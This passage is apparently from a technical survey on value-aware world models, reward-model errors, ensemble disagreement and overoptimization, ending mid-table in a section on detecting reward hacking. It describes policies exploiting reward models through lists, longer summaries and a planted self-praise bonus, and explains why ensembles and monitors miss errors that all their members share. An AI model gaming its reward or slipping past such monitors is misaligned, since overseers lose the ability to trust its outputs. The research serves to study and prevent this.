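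Value-aware model learning, which Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes the training objective to reflect this:

$$\min_{\hat M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \max_{V \in \mathcal{V}} \Big| V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'' \sim \hat M(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V(s'')] \Big|^2$$

For each transition in the data $\mathcal{D}$, the loss compares the value of the state that followed with the average value of the states the model predicts. Nobody knows the true value function in advance, so the loss uses the worst case over a set of candidates $\mathcal{V}$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the aim as a model that is wrong only in ways that do not matter for value.

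How much this saves depends on which candidate functions $\mathcal{V}$ contains. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function below a certain steepness, the loss is equivalent to the squared distance between the predicted and real distributions of next states. Protecting against all of these functions therefore restores much of the need for general accuracy. Later methods use only the system's current estimate of the value function.

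Christopher Grimm and colleagues generalized the idea in 2020. Given the correct rewards, they count a model as value-equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if, for every state, every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and every $V$ in $\mathcal{V}$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim \hat M}[V(s')] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim M}[V(s')]$$

where $M$ is the real environment. Many models satisfy this for a small set of policies and functions. As the sets grow, fewer do, until only the real environment is left.

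The best-known system of this type is MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its model predicts rewards, values and good moves, but not the next board or screen. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training as a search for a value-equivalent model.

Despite MuZero's success, Wei and colleagues report mixed results for value-based losses. One version matched likelihood training when the neural network was large, and beat it when the network had fewer layers or the data included irrelevant variables. Another beat likelihood training on a simple control problem with irrelevant variables, but only matched it on simulated robots. The gains are clearest when a model cannot represent everything.

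The losses can also favor a model that gets the average value wrong. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that common versions, including MuZero's, favor predictions that vary too little when the model is random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 10, for an average of 5. A model that correctly samples both states incurs an extra penalty of 25, the variance of its predictions. A model that always predicts a state worth 4 incurs a penalty of only 1, its squared error from the true average, so it gets the lower loss. Subtracting an estimate of the variance from the loss corrects the model's training. On simulated robots, this clearly improved MuZero-style training for a humanoid and made less difference for a dog.

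A model that accurately estimates the value of familiar policies may still misjudge new ones. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks and found that their models' value estimates became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the data. This limited how much planning could improve the policy. MuZero partly avoids the problem because it searches mainly among moves that its learned policy already favors, where its model is more accurate.

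Continuing to train the model also helps. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compared a fixed model with one that kept learning as the policy changed. Late in training, on the comparisons with the largest predicted gaps in value, the agreement rate was 53–64% for the fixed model and 88–93% for the one that kept learning, though these figures come from a single random seed.

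### When the reward changes or is wrong

Value equivalence makes a model's errors harmless for a particular set of values. If those values omit a harm, the model may omit it too. For example, if the cleanup script's developer counts only disk space, a value-aware loss doesn't train the model to distinguish a folder with backups from one without. If the developer later adds a penalty for lost backups, the model may lack the information to predict them. In that case, a safeguard that reads the model's uncertainty would also have nothing to detect, because the model doesn't represent whether a folder contains backups. Training the model to predict the contents of folders would at least have rewarded it for learning the difference.

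Wei and colleagues say it is unclear whether the biases that help a model on its original task would help on a new one, and that misspecified rewards are probably harder to identify and debug in these systems. Two quite different models can lead to the same best policy, so an engineer who finds a false prediction cannot assume that it is a fault. Correcting only that prediction might even make the agent's decisions worse, because its error may have been canceling out others.

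Training on more tasks should reduce the problem, since each new reward makes more facts matter. *VPFlow* (2026) defines equivalence relative to a goal, so two predicted states count as the same only if they are equally good for reaching it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent's implicit predictions, inferred from its behavior, became more accurate as it learned to handle more goals. The test used an artificial environment with only 20 states and five actions.

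It is less certain that breadth has this effect in large systems. Wei and colleagues report that a value-based system trained on 80 control tasks performed almost twice as well after fine-tuning on new tasks as a system that started from scratch, but its developers did not check the accuracy of its model. In another project, training on many tasks did not make the models more accurate, though they were still useful. However many tasks a model is trained on, it may not represent a harm that none of their rewards includes.

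### Accurate rewards, poor policies

Reward models are trained to predict human comparisons, but their scores then become a policy's target. Suppose a reward model scores 9,999 of 10,000 possible responses perfectly and overrates the last, a harmful one, by 10 points. If the test data contain every response equally often, the average error is only 0.001 points, yet a policy that simply maximizes the score may choose the harmful response every time.

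Fluri, Lang and colleagues treat the general case in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They prove that, for a given data distribution, a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are distributions under which a reward model can stay within that error and still produce a policy with high regret. They show that similar problems remain when training penalizes changes to the policy.

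How accurate a model must be therefore depends on which situations its data cover. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds regret in a related case by a constant times the average error in the estimated values. The constant contains the square root of the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a situation and how often the data include it. If the data underrepresent an important situation by a factor of 100, the bound is ten times looser. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly evaluates a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it produces, instead of by its prediction error on the original data.

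Errors in the labels can lead to high regret even with unlimited data. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for labels from people who confuse a useful step with a good outcome. In its example, an agent starts in a neutral state and can try to enter a penalized state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can move to a state with a reward of, say, 10, and then return to the start. If half of its attempts to enter the penalized state succeed, the best policy earns an average of 2.25 per step. But if people compare states by how promising they are, the reward model that best fits their comparisons scores the penalized state 4.5 points above the start. A policy that optimizes this learned reward stays in the penalized state forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step.

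A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be poor at training a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. If all the responses a policy is likely to produce get nearly the same score, training only weakly favors the better ones. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

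They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the "true" reward. They compressed the gaps between its scores without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the language model's own responses correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only seven reward signals, including the compressed one, so they are weak evidence about reward models in general.

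Accuracy still matters. One public reward model gave high variance and a large rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and did not produce a higher true reward. With longer training, imperfect reward models became more prone to overoptimization. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores.

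A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on which responses developers test it on. Of the five reward models, the one trained on none of the policy's own responses was the most accurate on a standard dataset, at 76%, but the least accurate on the policy's responses, at 59%. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern tended to train policies poorly and to cause overoptimization.

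### Calibrated on average

Uncertainty estimates can fail for the same reason. Estimates are calibrated if, for example, events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. Developers often check this over a whole test set, but a plan may lead to situations that make up a small and unusual part of that set, where the estimates can be miscalibrated.

Suppose the firm has 1,000 old folders, five of which hold needed backups, and the assistant gives each folder a 0.5% chance of holding some. This estimate is perfectly calibrated across all the folders. But to free disk space, the assistant starts by deleting the ten largest, which include all five with backups. It estimates a gain of 4.95 points per folder, but the actual result is an average loss of 495. It also estimates that checking each folder first is worth 5 points, when checking these ten would save an average of 500 points per folder.

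The folders were an unlucky case, but planning can make such cases common because, like best-of-n selection, it favors overrated options. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that an agent may seek out the few states in which an otherwise accurate model makes mistakes. Measured uncertainty does not always reveal those states. In Wang's experiment, disagreement among the models in an ensemble was almost unrelated to the danger of a collision, and penalizing it led to more collisions.

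In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied planners that use simulators a language model has written as code. Developers accept such a simulator if it reproduces a sample of real transitions. In one test, a cart could collect a small reward on its left, while a wall blocked the way to a larger one on its right. A simulator that omitted the wall was exact everywhere else. In the hardest setting, only 0.24% of random runs touched the wall, so a test of 100 runs would miss it 79% of the time. A planner using this simulator drove the cart into the wall in every episode and lost nearly all the reward it could have earned. Only about 2% of the planner's queries fell in the region where the test was provably informative.

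When the sample included contact with a simple barrier, such as the wall, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts, but for two-dimensional obstacles, none of 156 attempts recovered the rule. When the sample contained no contact, simulators with and without the wall could fit it equally well. Several simulators written from that sample could all omit the wall, and their predictions would then agree at the place where the cart gets stuck.

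## What disagreement among reward models shows

Reward models that share a flaw can all give a bad response a high score. They can also give widely different scores while ranking every response identically. A safeguard that treats disagreement as a measure of uncertainty would miss the error in the first case, and in the second it would report uncertainty that has no effect on which response ranks highest.

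### Combining the scores

If $J$ reward models give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_J$, with mean $\bar r$, the usual rules for combining them are:

$$\text{mean: } \bar r \qquad\quad \text{minimum: } \min_j r_j \qquad\quad \text{penalized mean: } \bar r - \lambda \times \text{spread}$$

Averaging the reward models' scores cancels errors in opposite directions, but a single large overestimate still raises the mean. If four models correctly score a bad response at 0 and the fifth scores it at 10, the mean is 2 and the minimum is 0. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that the minimum is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. However, one overly harsh model can give a good response a low minimum score.

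The penalized mean is a compromise, and $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement lowers the score. Coste and colleagues measure disagreement by the variance of the scores, while Eisenstein and colleagues use the standard deviation. The choice affects how $\lambda$ is tuned, because doubling all the scores doubles their standard deviation but quadruples their variance. A variance penalty that suits one ensemble may therefore be far too strong for another whose scores cover a wider range.

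### Different scores, same ranking

Bradley-Terry training fits only the differences between a reward model's scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those scores doesn't change the preferences it predicts. Suppose two reward models score a short and a long answer to a manager's question. The first gives the short answer 3 and the long one 1, and the second gives them −2 and −4. The models' scores for each answer are five points apart, but this disagreement is decision-irrelevant because both models predict an 88% chance that the manager prefers the short answer.

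The constants do more damage when the models also rank the answers differently. Suppose the second model prefers the long answer and gives the short one −4 and the long one −2. The minimum scores are −4 and −2, so the ensemble picks the long answer. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores makes them 6 and 8, which leaves its predictions unchanged, but the minimum scores become 3 and 1, and the ensemble picks the short answer. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean produces the same reversal. Under the plain mean, the two answers tie, and they stay tied after the change because the constant raises both means equally.

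Eisenstein and colleagues remove most of this freedom with their penalty on the sum of the two scores. For each pair of responses, of which people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the training loss becomes:

$$-\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

With a small $\eta$ (they used 0.01), the added term barely affects the gap between the two scores. In the example, the first model's scores would move to about 1 and −1, and the second model's to −1 and 1. All three rules would then score the two answers equally, which is reasonable because the models have equal and opposite preferences. *RewardUQ* uses the same term in its own ensembles and calls it a crucial step that developers often overlook. Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses, such as labels for factual accuracy, don't need the term because the ratings fix the constant.

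Developers can also avoid the problem by measuring the spread of the predicted preferences, where the constants cancel. Unlike the spread of raw scores for one response, this measure concerns rankings rather than absolute scores. Best-of-n selection uses only rankings, so uncertainty about absolute scores matters only if it could change which response ranks first.

### Disagreement and shared error

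Once the constants are removed, the remaining disagreement comes from the models' errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much of the error this disagreement captures. With all the models on a common scale, model $j$'s score is the response's true quality plus an error $e_j$. Each error averages zero over the candidate responses and has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$.

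The error of the mean score is $\bar e$, the average of the $J$ errors. Its variance sums $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, all divided by $J^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Disagreement $D$ is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The true quality is the same in every score, so it drops out and only the errors remain:

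$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{J}\sum_j e_j^2 - \bar e^2\Big] = \sigma^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

The two quantities add up to $\sigma^2$. So if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree less has the larger error in its mean score.

In a hypothetical example, two ensembles each contain five reward models, and each model has an error variance of 1. The errors have a correlation of 0.8 in one ensemble and are uncorrelated in the other. A policy generates 32 responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score.

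| | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disagreement | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Variance of the mean's error | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Upper bound on overstatement | 2.41 | 1.18 |
| Expected overstatement if quality and errors are normal | 1.28 | 0.38 |
| Expected loss of quality under the same assumption | 0.54 | 0.18 |

Overstatement is the amount by which the mean score of the selected response exceeds its true quality. The upper bound relies on the errors having tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, here the variance of the mean's error. The selected response's error cannot exceed the largest error among the $K$ candidates. For any positive $t$, that largest error satisfies

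$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \bar e_k\big] \le \frac{1}{t}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t \bar e_k}\big] \le \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{t v}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, which gives a bound of $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, increasing by a factor of only about 1.4 when $K$ goes from 32 to 1,024.

A higher ceiling does not by itself imply a larger overstatement, and the ceilings are loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, with normally distributed quality and errors. The overstatement never exceeded 56% of the ceiling. The last two rows of the table therefore give the exact expectations for their simulated setting, in which true quality has a variance of 1. The ensemble whose members disagree less overstates the quality of its choice by more than three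 times as much as the other ensemble, and loses three times as much quality.

Adding models helps little if their errors are highly correlated. The mean of $J$ models is as accurate as the mean of $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.8, five models are as accurate as 1.2 independent models, and adding more can't raise that number above 1.25.

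A penalty on disagreement doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. If the models' errors are normally distributed with the same variance for every response, the disagreement about a response is statistically independent of the error in its mean score. The penalty then adds only noise to the ranking. It can help if the errors vary more on some responses, such as those unlike the training data, than on others.

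### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation from the scores alone can measure shared error. Each score is the sum of a response's true quality and the model's error. Let $h$ be any function of the responses that averages zero over the candidates. Adding $h$ to each response's true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores, and therefore the disagreement among models, unchanged, but it changes the error in the mean score by $-h$.

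Suppose five reward models all score an answer two points higher if it is formatted as a list. The models are right for a manager who finds lists two points more useful, but all five overrate lists by two points for a manager who doesn't care about the format. Because the scores are the same for both managers, they don't show which case is true. A developer could ask the manager, or make an assumption about how the models' errors are structured.

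Outside evidence also contains errors. If a developer treats one stronger model's scores as the truth, noise in those scores enters the measured error of every ensemble member and looks exactly like shared error. In a simulation where the true variance of the mean's error was 0.625, Afrin and Shihab estimated it as 1.626 with one noisy reference and 0.623 with two references whose errors were independent. Independent references are hard to find in practice, though. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

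Afrin and Shihab ran a small audit on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems whose answers a program can check. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 candidate answers to each problem, and every possible subset of five reward models was used to choose among them. Choosing by the mean score of all five gave a correct answer on 12 of the 120 test problems. The minimum and the penalized mean each gave 13, and the single reward model that had done best on other problems gave 9. At least one candidate was correct on 44 of the problems.

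The differences among these rules are too small to be reliable. Compared with the average single model, the mean of five picked a correct answer on 2.8% more of the problems (95% interval 0.3% to 5.8%) and overestimated the answers it chose by less. The language model got only 3% of its answers right, so these results are weak evidence about stronger generators or other tasks. In a separate test, four reward models from three families had such correlated errors that they were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. That test measured errors against another reward model, whose noise would have made the errors look more correlated than they were.

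### What ensembles improved

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), the first careful test of ensemble disagreement for such models, found that using disagreement to select comparisons for labeling made the reward model no more accurate than selecting them at random. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model with 417 million parameters. Each member got a new random final layer and was trained on a different random half of the human comparisons, which concerned summaries of Reddit posts. The test then selected 4,096 comparisons for people to label, favoring those on which the members disagreed most.

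To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labelers with a model whose preference probabilities they knew exactly, so they could check whether the ensemble disagreed more on comparisons where its error was larger. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean they ranked the comparisons identically. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement was a poor guide to where those predictions were wrong. The per-prompt constants cannot explain this result, because Gleave and Irving measured disagreement as the variance of the predicted preferences. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

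Coste and colleagues used the same kind of ensemble for a different purpose, to resist overoptimization, and got much better results. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on its labels for pairs of responses. The five started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. In some experiments, the researchers made a random 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people.

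With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles raised the final true reward by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by up to about 75% when labels were noisy. Selecting by the minimum or the penalized mean caused no overoptimization in either case, while selecting by the plain mean did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalized mean reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it without a small KL penalty of 0.01. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

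With noisy labels, the ensemble's variance rose about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% when it optimized the penalized mean. This suggests that the penalty worked by discouraging responses that some members overrated and others did not.

The experiment's labels came from the true reward, apart from random mistakes, which favored ensembles because there was no systematic bias for all five models to learn. Human labelers who share a preference for confident answers would add an error that none of the three rules can detect.

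### Faults that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on real human comparisons, separating the variation due to pretraining from the variation due to fine-tuning. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each size and task. These 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on pairs of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

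The models' selections differed in ways that their accuracy scores did not show. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% of the time if they did not. These figures depend only on how each model ranked the summaries, so the constants do not affect them.

The reward models also overrated the winning summaries. On average, a model gave its own choice a score of 2.88, while other models with the same pretraining gave it 2.63 and models with different pretraining gave it 2.35. About half of that 0.53-point gap was therefore an error shared by models with the same pretraining.

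Ensembles of five models with different pretraining accordingly did best. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original policy:

| Reward used to select the best of 64 | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |
| Penalized mean of five, different pretraining | 89.5% |
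| Minimum of five, different pretraining | 88.3% |

What made the reward models differ mattered more here than how cautiously their scores were combined. With the smallest models, the penalized mean did slightly better than the plain mean.

In reinforcement learning, ensembles whose members were pretrained differently again beat the alternatives but did not prevent overoptimization. On the Reddit task with the smallest reward models, setting the KL penalty to its lowest value reduced the judged reward for every kind of ensemble. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it probably shared some of their errors. A separate language model not trained on those comparisons detected more overoptimization.

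Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what the policies had learned to exploit. In an assistant task, about half of the answers became lists after training with the ensemble or with any of three of its five members alone. Only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and people preferred them no more often than they rejected them. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Ensembles helped little on that task, and varying the pretraining made little difference, presumably because every model rewarded the same simple strategy.

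The paper's explanation is that ensemble members disagree mainly about close calls. But a policy can move far from such cases, into a region with no training data where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Disagreement can still grow during training as a policy exploits one model's peculiarities. Developers can therefore track it as a warning sign, but it will not reveal a fault that all the members share, like the lists.

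### Why different pretraining helps

Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of comparisons mostly adjusts how a reward model uses features it learned in pretraining. If the five models in an ensemble have the same pretraining, they start with the same features and tend to pick up the same shortcuts. Gleave and Irving described this as a tradeoff, because staying close to a pretrained model lets a reward model learn from few comparisons but also keeps the ensemble's members alike.

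Suppose a model's error variance of 1 has three independent parts: 0.4 from the labels and the training recipe, 0.4 from pretraining, and 0.2 from fine-tuning. Averaging five models with the same pretraining reduces only the fine-tuning part, for a total of 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2/5, or 0.84. This is the ensemble with a correlation of 0.8 in the earlier table. Averaging five models with different pretraining reduces both the pretraining and fine-tuning parts, for a total of 0.4 + 0.6/5, or 0.52, and the bound for the best of 32 falls from 2.41 to 1.90. Neither ensemble reduces the 0.4 from the labels and recipe, because all the models share that error.

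Pretraining several models is expensive. Using existing models from different companies is cheaper, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that this provides less variety than one might hope. They compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, tested on harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may come from certain wrong answers being more tempting than others, rather than from a common training history.

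More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies and architectures. In the set of 71 models, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than an average pair. The members of an ensemble of the best available models may therefore have small errors that are mostly shared.

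These figures concern which answer a model picks, so they are closer to rankings than to absolute scores. Kim and colleagues also tested absolute scores by asking 20 models to rate how well résumés fit job descriptions. They measured each model's error by subtracting a human rating from the model's rating. The errors had a correlation of about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than about 1.5 independent ones. The true correlation is probably lower, because noise in the human ratings counts as an error that all the models share.

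Panels of AI judges have the same weakness. Afrin and Shihab report that Guneet Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), found that nine leading models from seven families were worth only about two independent votes. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 under the formula for effective size. Kim and colleagues show that a model acting as judge marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake itself, and so overestimated the accuracy of weaker models.

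### Testing newer measures of uncertainty

Researchers have since developed alternatives that need less compute than full ensembles. *RewardUQ* compared four kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model, using base models with up to 32 billion parameters. Two were ensembles whose members share one language model and differ only in a small set of added parameters. The third randomly switched off parts of a single model to vary its scores. The last fitted a Bayesian linear model to a language model's internal features, so its uncertainty is greatest for responses whose features are unlike those in the training data.

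No method was consistently best. The base model's size and initialization mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that keep the base model fixed did much better when it had already been trained on millions of preference comparisons. *RewardUQ* did not test whether any of the methods reduces overoptimization. Starting every ensemble member from the same preference-trained model could increase the error they share.

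The main metric in *RewardUQ* evaluates rankings, but it relies on uncertainty about absolute scores. Each response gets an interval around its mean score, with a width based on how much the models' scores vary. A ranking of two responses counts as confident if their intervals do not overlap. The metric adds points for confident correct rankings and subtracts points for confident wrong ones. Because people supplied the correct rankings, the metric can reveal errors the models share, at least on the kinds of responses in the test set.

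Computing a separate interval for each answer's score can also exaggerate doubt about the ranking. If one reward model scores two answers 3 and 1, and another scores them −2 and −4, the answers' intervals overlap even though both models prefer the first answer by 2 points. Centering each model's scores removes this overlap. But a model may still overrate two similar answers by the same amount, which widens both intervals without affecting the ranking of the answers.

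In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a single reward model that predicts a range of ratings for each response. They adjust the ranges on held-out data so that 90% of them contain the actual rating. During reinforcement learning, responses with wide ranges would have less influence on the policy. This is milder than pessimistic methods that assume a low reward wherever the predicted reward is uncertain.

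The paper's tests, however, concern only absolute scores. They measure how well the model predicts ratings for the half of the test responses with the narrowest ranges. On the UltraFeedback dataset, its predictions explained 79% of the variance in the ratings for that half, compared with 63% for a standard ensemble and 56% for a randomly chosen half scored by a model without uncertainty estimates. The abstract mentions less reward hacking, but the experiments include no reinforcement learning.

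A reward model can predict ratings well across a dataset without being good at choosing among responses to one prompt. It may have learned mainly which prompts tend to get low-rated answers. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 audit by Eddie Landesberg that found this problem in an AI judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's overall correlation with the reference labels came mostly from differences between prompts, so it greatly overstated how much the judge helped in picking the best response.

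The ranges that Pan and colleagues predict also reflect any bias in the ratings. If raters consistently rate confident but wrong answers two points too high, a well-calibrated range will contain the inflated rating, and it will be narrow because the raters agree.

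## Detecting when a policy exploits its reward model

When a policy exploits errors in its reward model, the proxy reward typically keeps rising, while the true reward rises at first and then falls. Outside of experiments, developers see only the proxy reward, so they need other signals to detect when the true reward has peaked.

### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the peak visible by replacing human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the true reward. They used the gold model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

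With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gain in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\quad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 point at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses. Picking the best of 22,000 gains only 0.75 points. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

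Simple random error in the proxy would not cause the true reward to fall. If true quality and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, expected true quality rises linearly with the proxy score. If their variances are also equal, it rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy score. The gap between proxy and true reward then widens without limit, but the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or depend on what the policy does. A widening gap alone therefore does not show that the policy has passed its peak true reward.

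*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula for this curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. Correcting for response length, an easy feature to exploit, did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

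Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified case in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $\kappa$ on the KL divergence,

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\kappa,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

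where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about the rest. Once $\kappa$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, moving the policy farther cannot raise this ceiling. Doubling the data moves that point by less than 0.7, so even a large increase in data justifies only a little more optimization.

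Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The experiments selected from or reweighted fixed sets of responses and did not include reinforcement learning. The formula limits the height of the peak but does not predict how far the true reward falls afterwards.

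### Distance from the starting policy

KL divergence is the easiest warning signal to obtain because developers can compute it without labels. It is also fairly consistent for a fixed reward model and training method. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A developer who has located the peak once could stop similar runs before they reach it.

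Finding the peak requires some measure of the true reward, though, and the result does not carry over to other methods. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much farther in KL divergence than best-of-n selection did for the same gain. Picking the best of 60,000 responses gives a KL divergence of only about 10.

KL divergence also counts changes that have no effect on quality. An office assistant that learns to end every message with a slogan may move farther from its original policy than one that learns to say, without checking, that the backups are safe. A KL penalty has the same weakness. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping, because it did not raise the true reward at a given KL distance. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

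### Rising uncertainty

Reward models can disagree more when a policy exploits flaws that only some of them have, as happened in the noisy-label experiments by Coste and colleagues. Measuring this disagreement cannot detect an error that all the models share.

Disagreement that tracks errors well on the original policy's responses may not do so on the responses the policy learns to produce. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit on overstatement to searches that react to earlier scores. The limit holds only if each new response's error still averages zero given the search's history, and the error distribution's tails are no heavier than before. A search that finds a flaw and returns to it breaks this condition because the next error is predictable.

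Neither *RewardUQ* nor Pan and colleagues tested whether their uncertainty estimates rise before the true reward falls.

### A judge held out of training

Developers can score the policy with a second reward model or AI judge that is not used in training. If the training score rises while the second score falls, the policy may be exploiting something that only the training reward model rewards.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created an ideal version of this test in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and health tasks. The reward was an AI judge's rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a planted feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The rubric score without the bonus acted as a second judge that differed from the training reward only by lacking this known flaw.

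The policy exploited the planted feature in six of eight runs. Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the two scores had clearly separated and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. The table compares these dates with the estimates of two detectors that had no information about the bonus. One was an AI agent that searched the training logs, and the other was a monitor that read the policy's reasoning.

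| Task and planted feature | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation (step) | Log-reading agent | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
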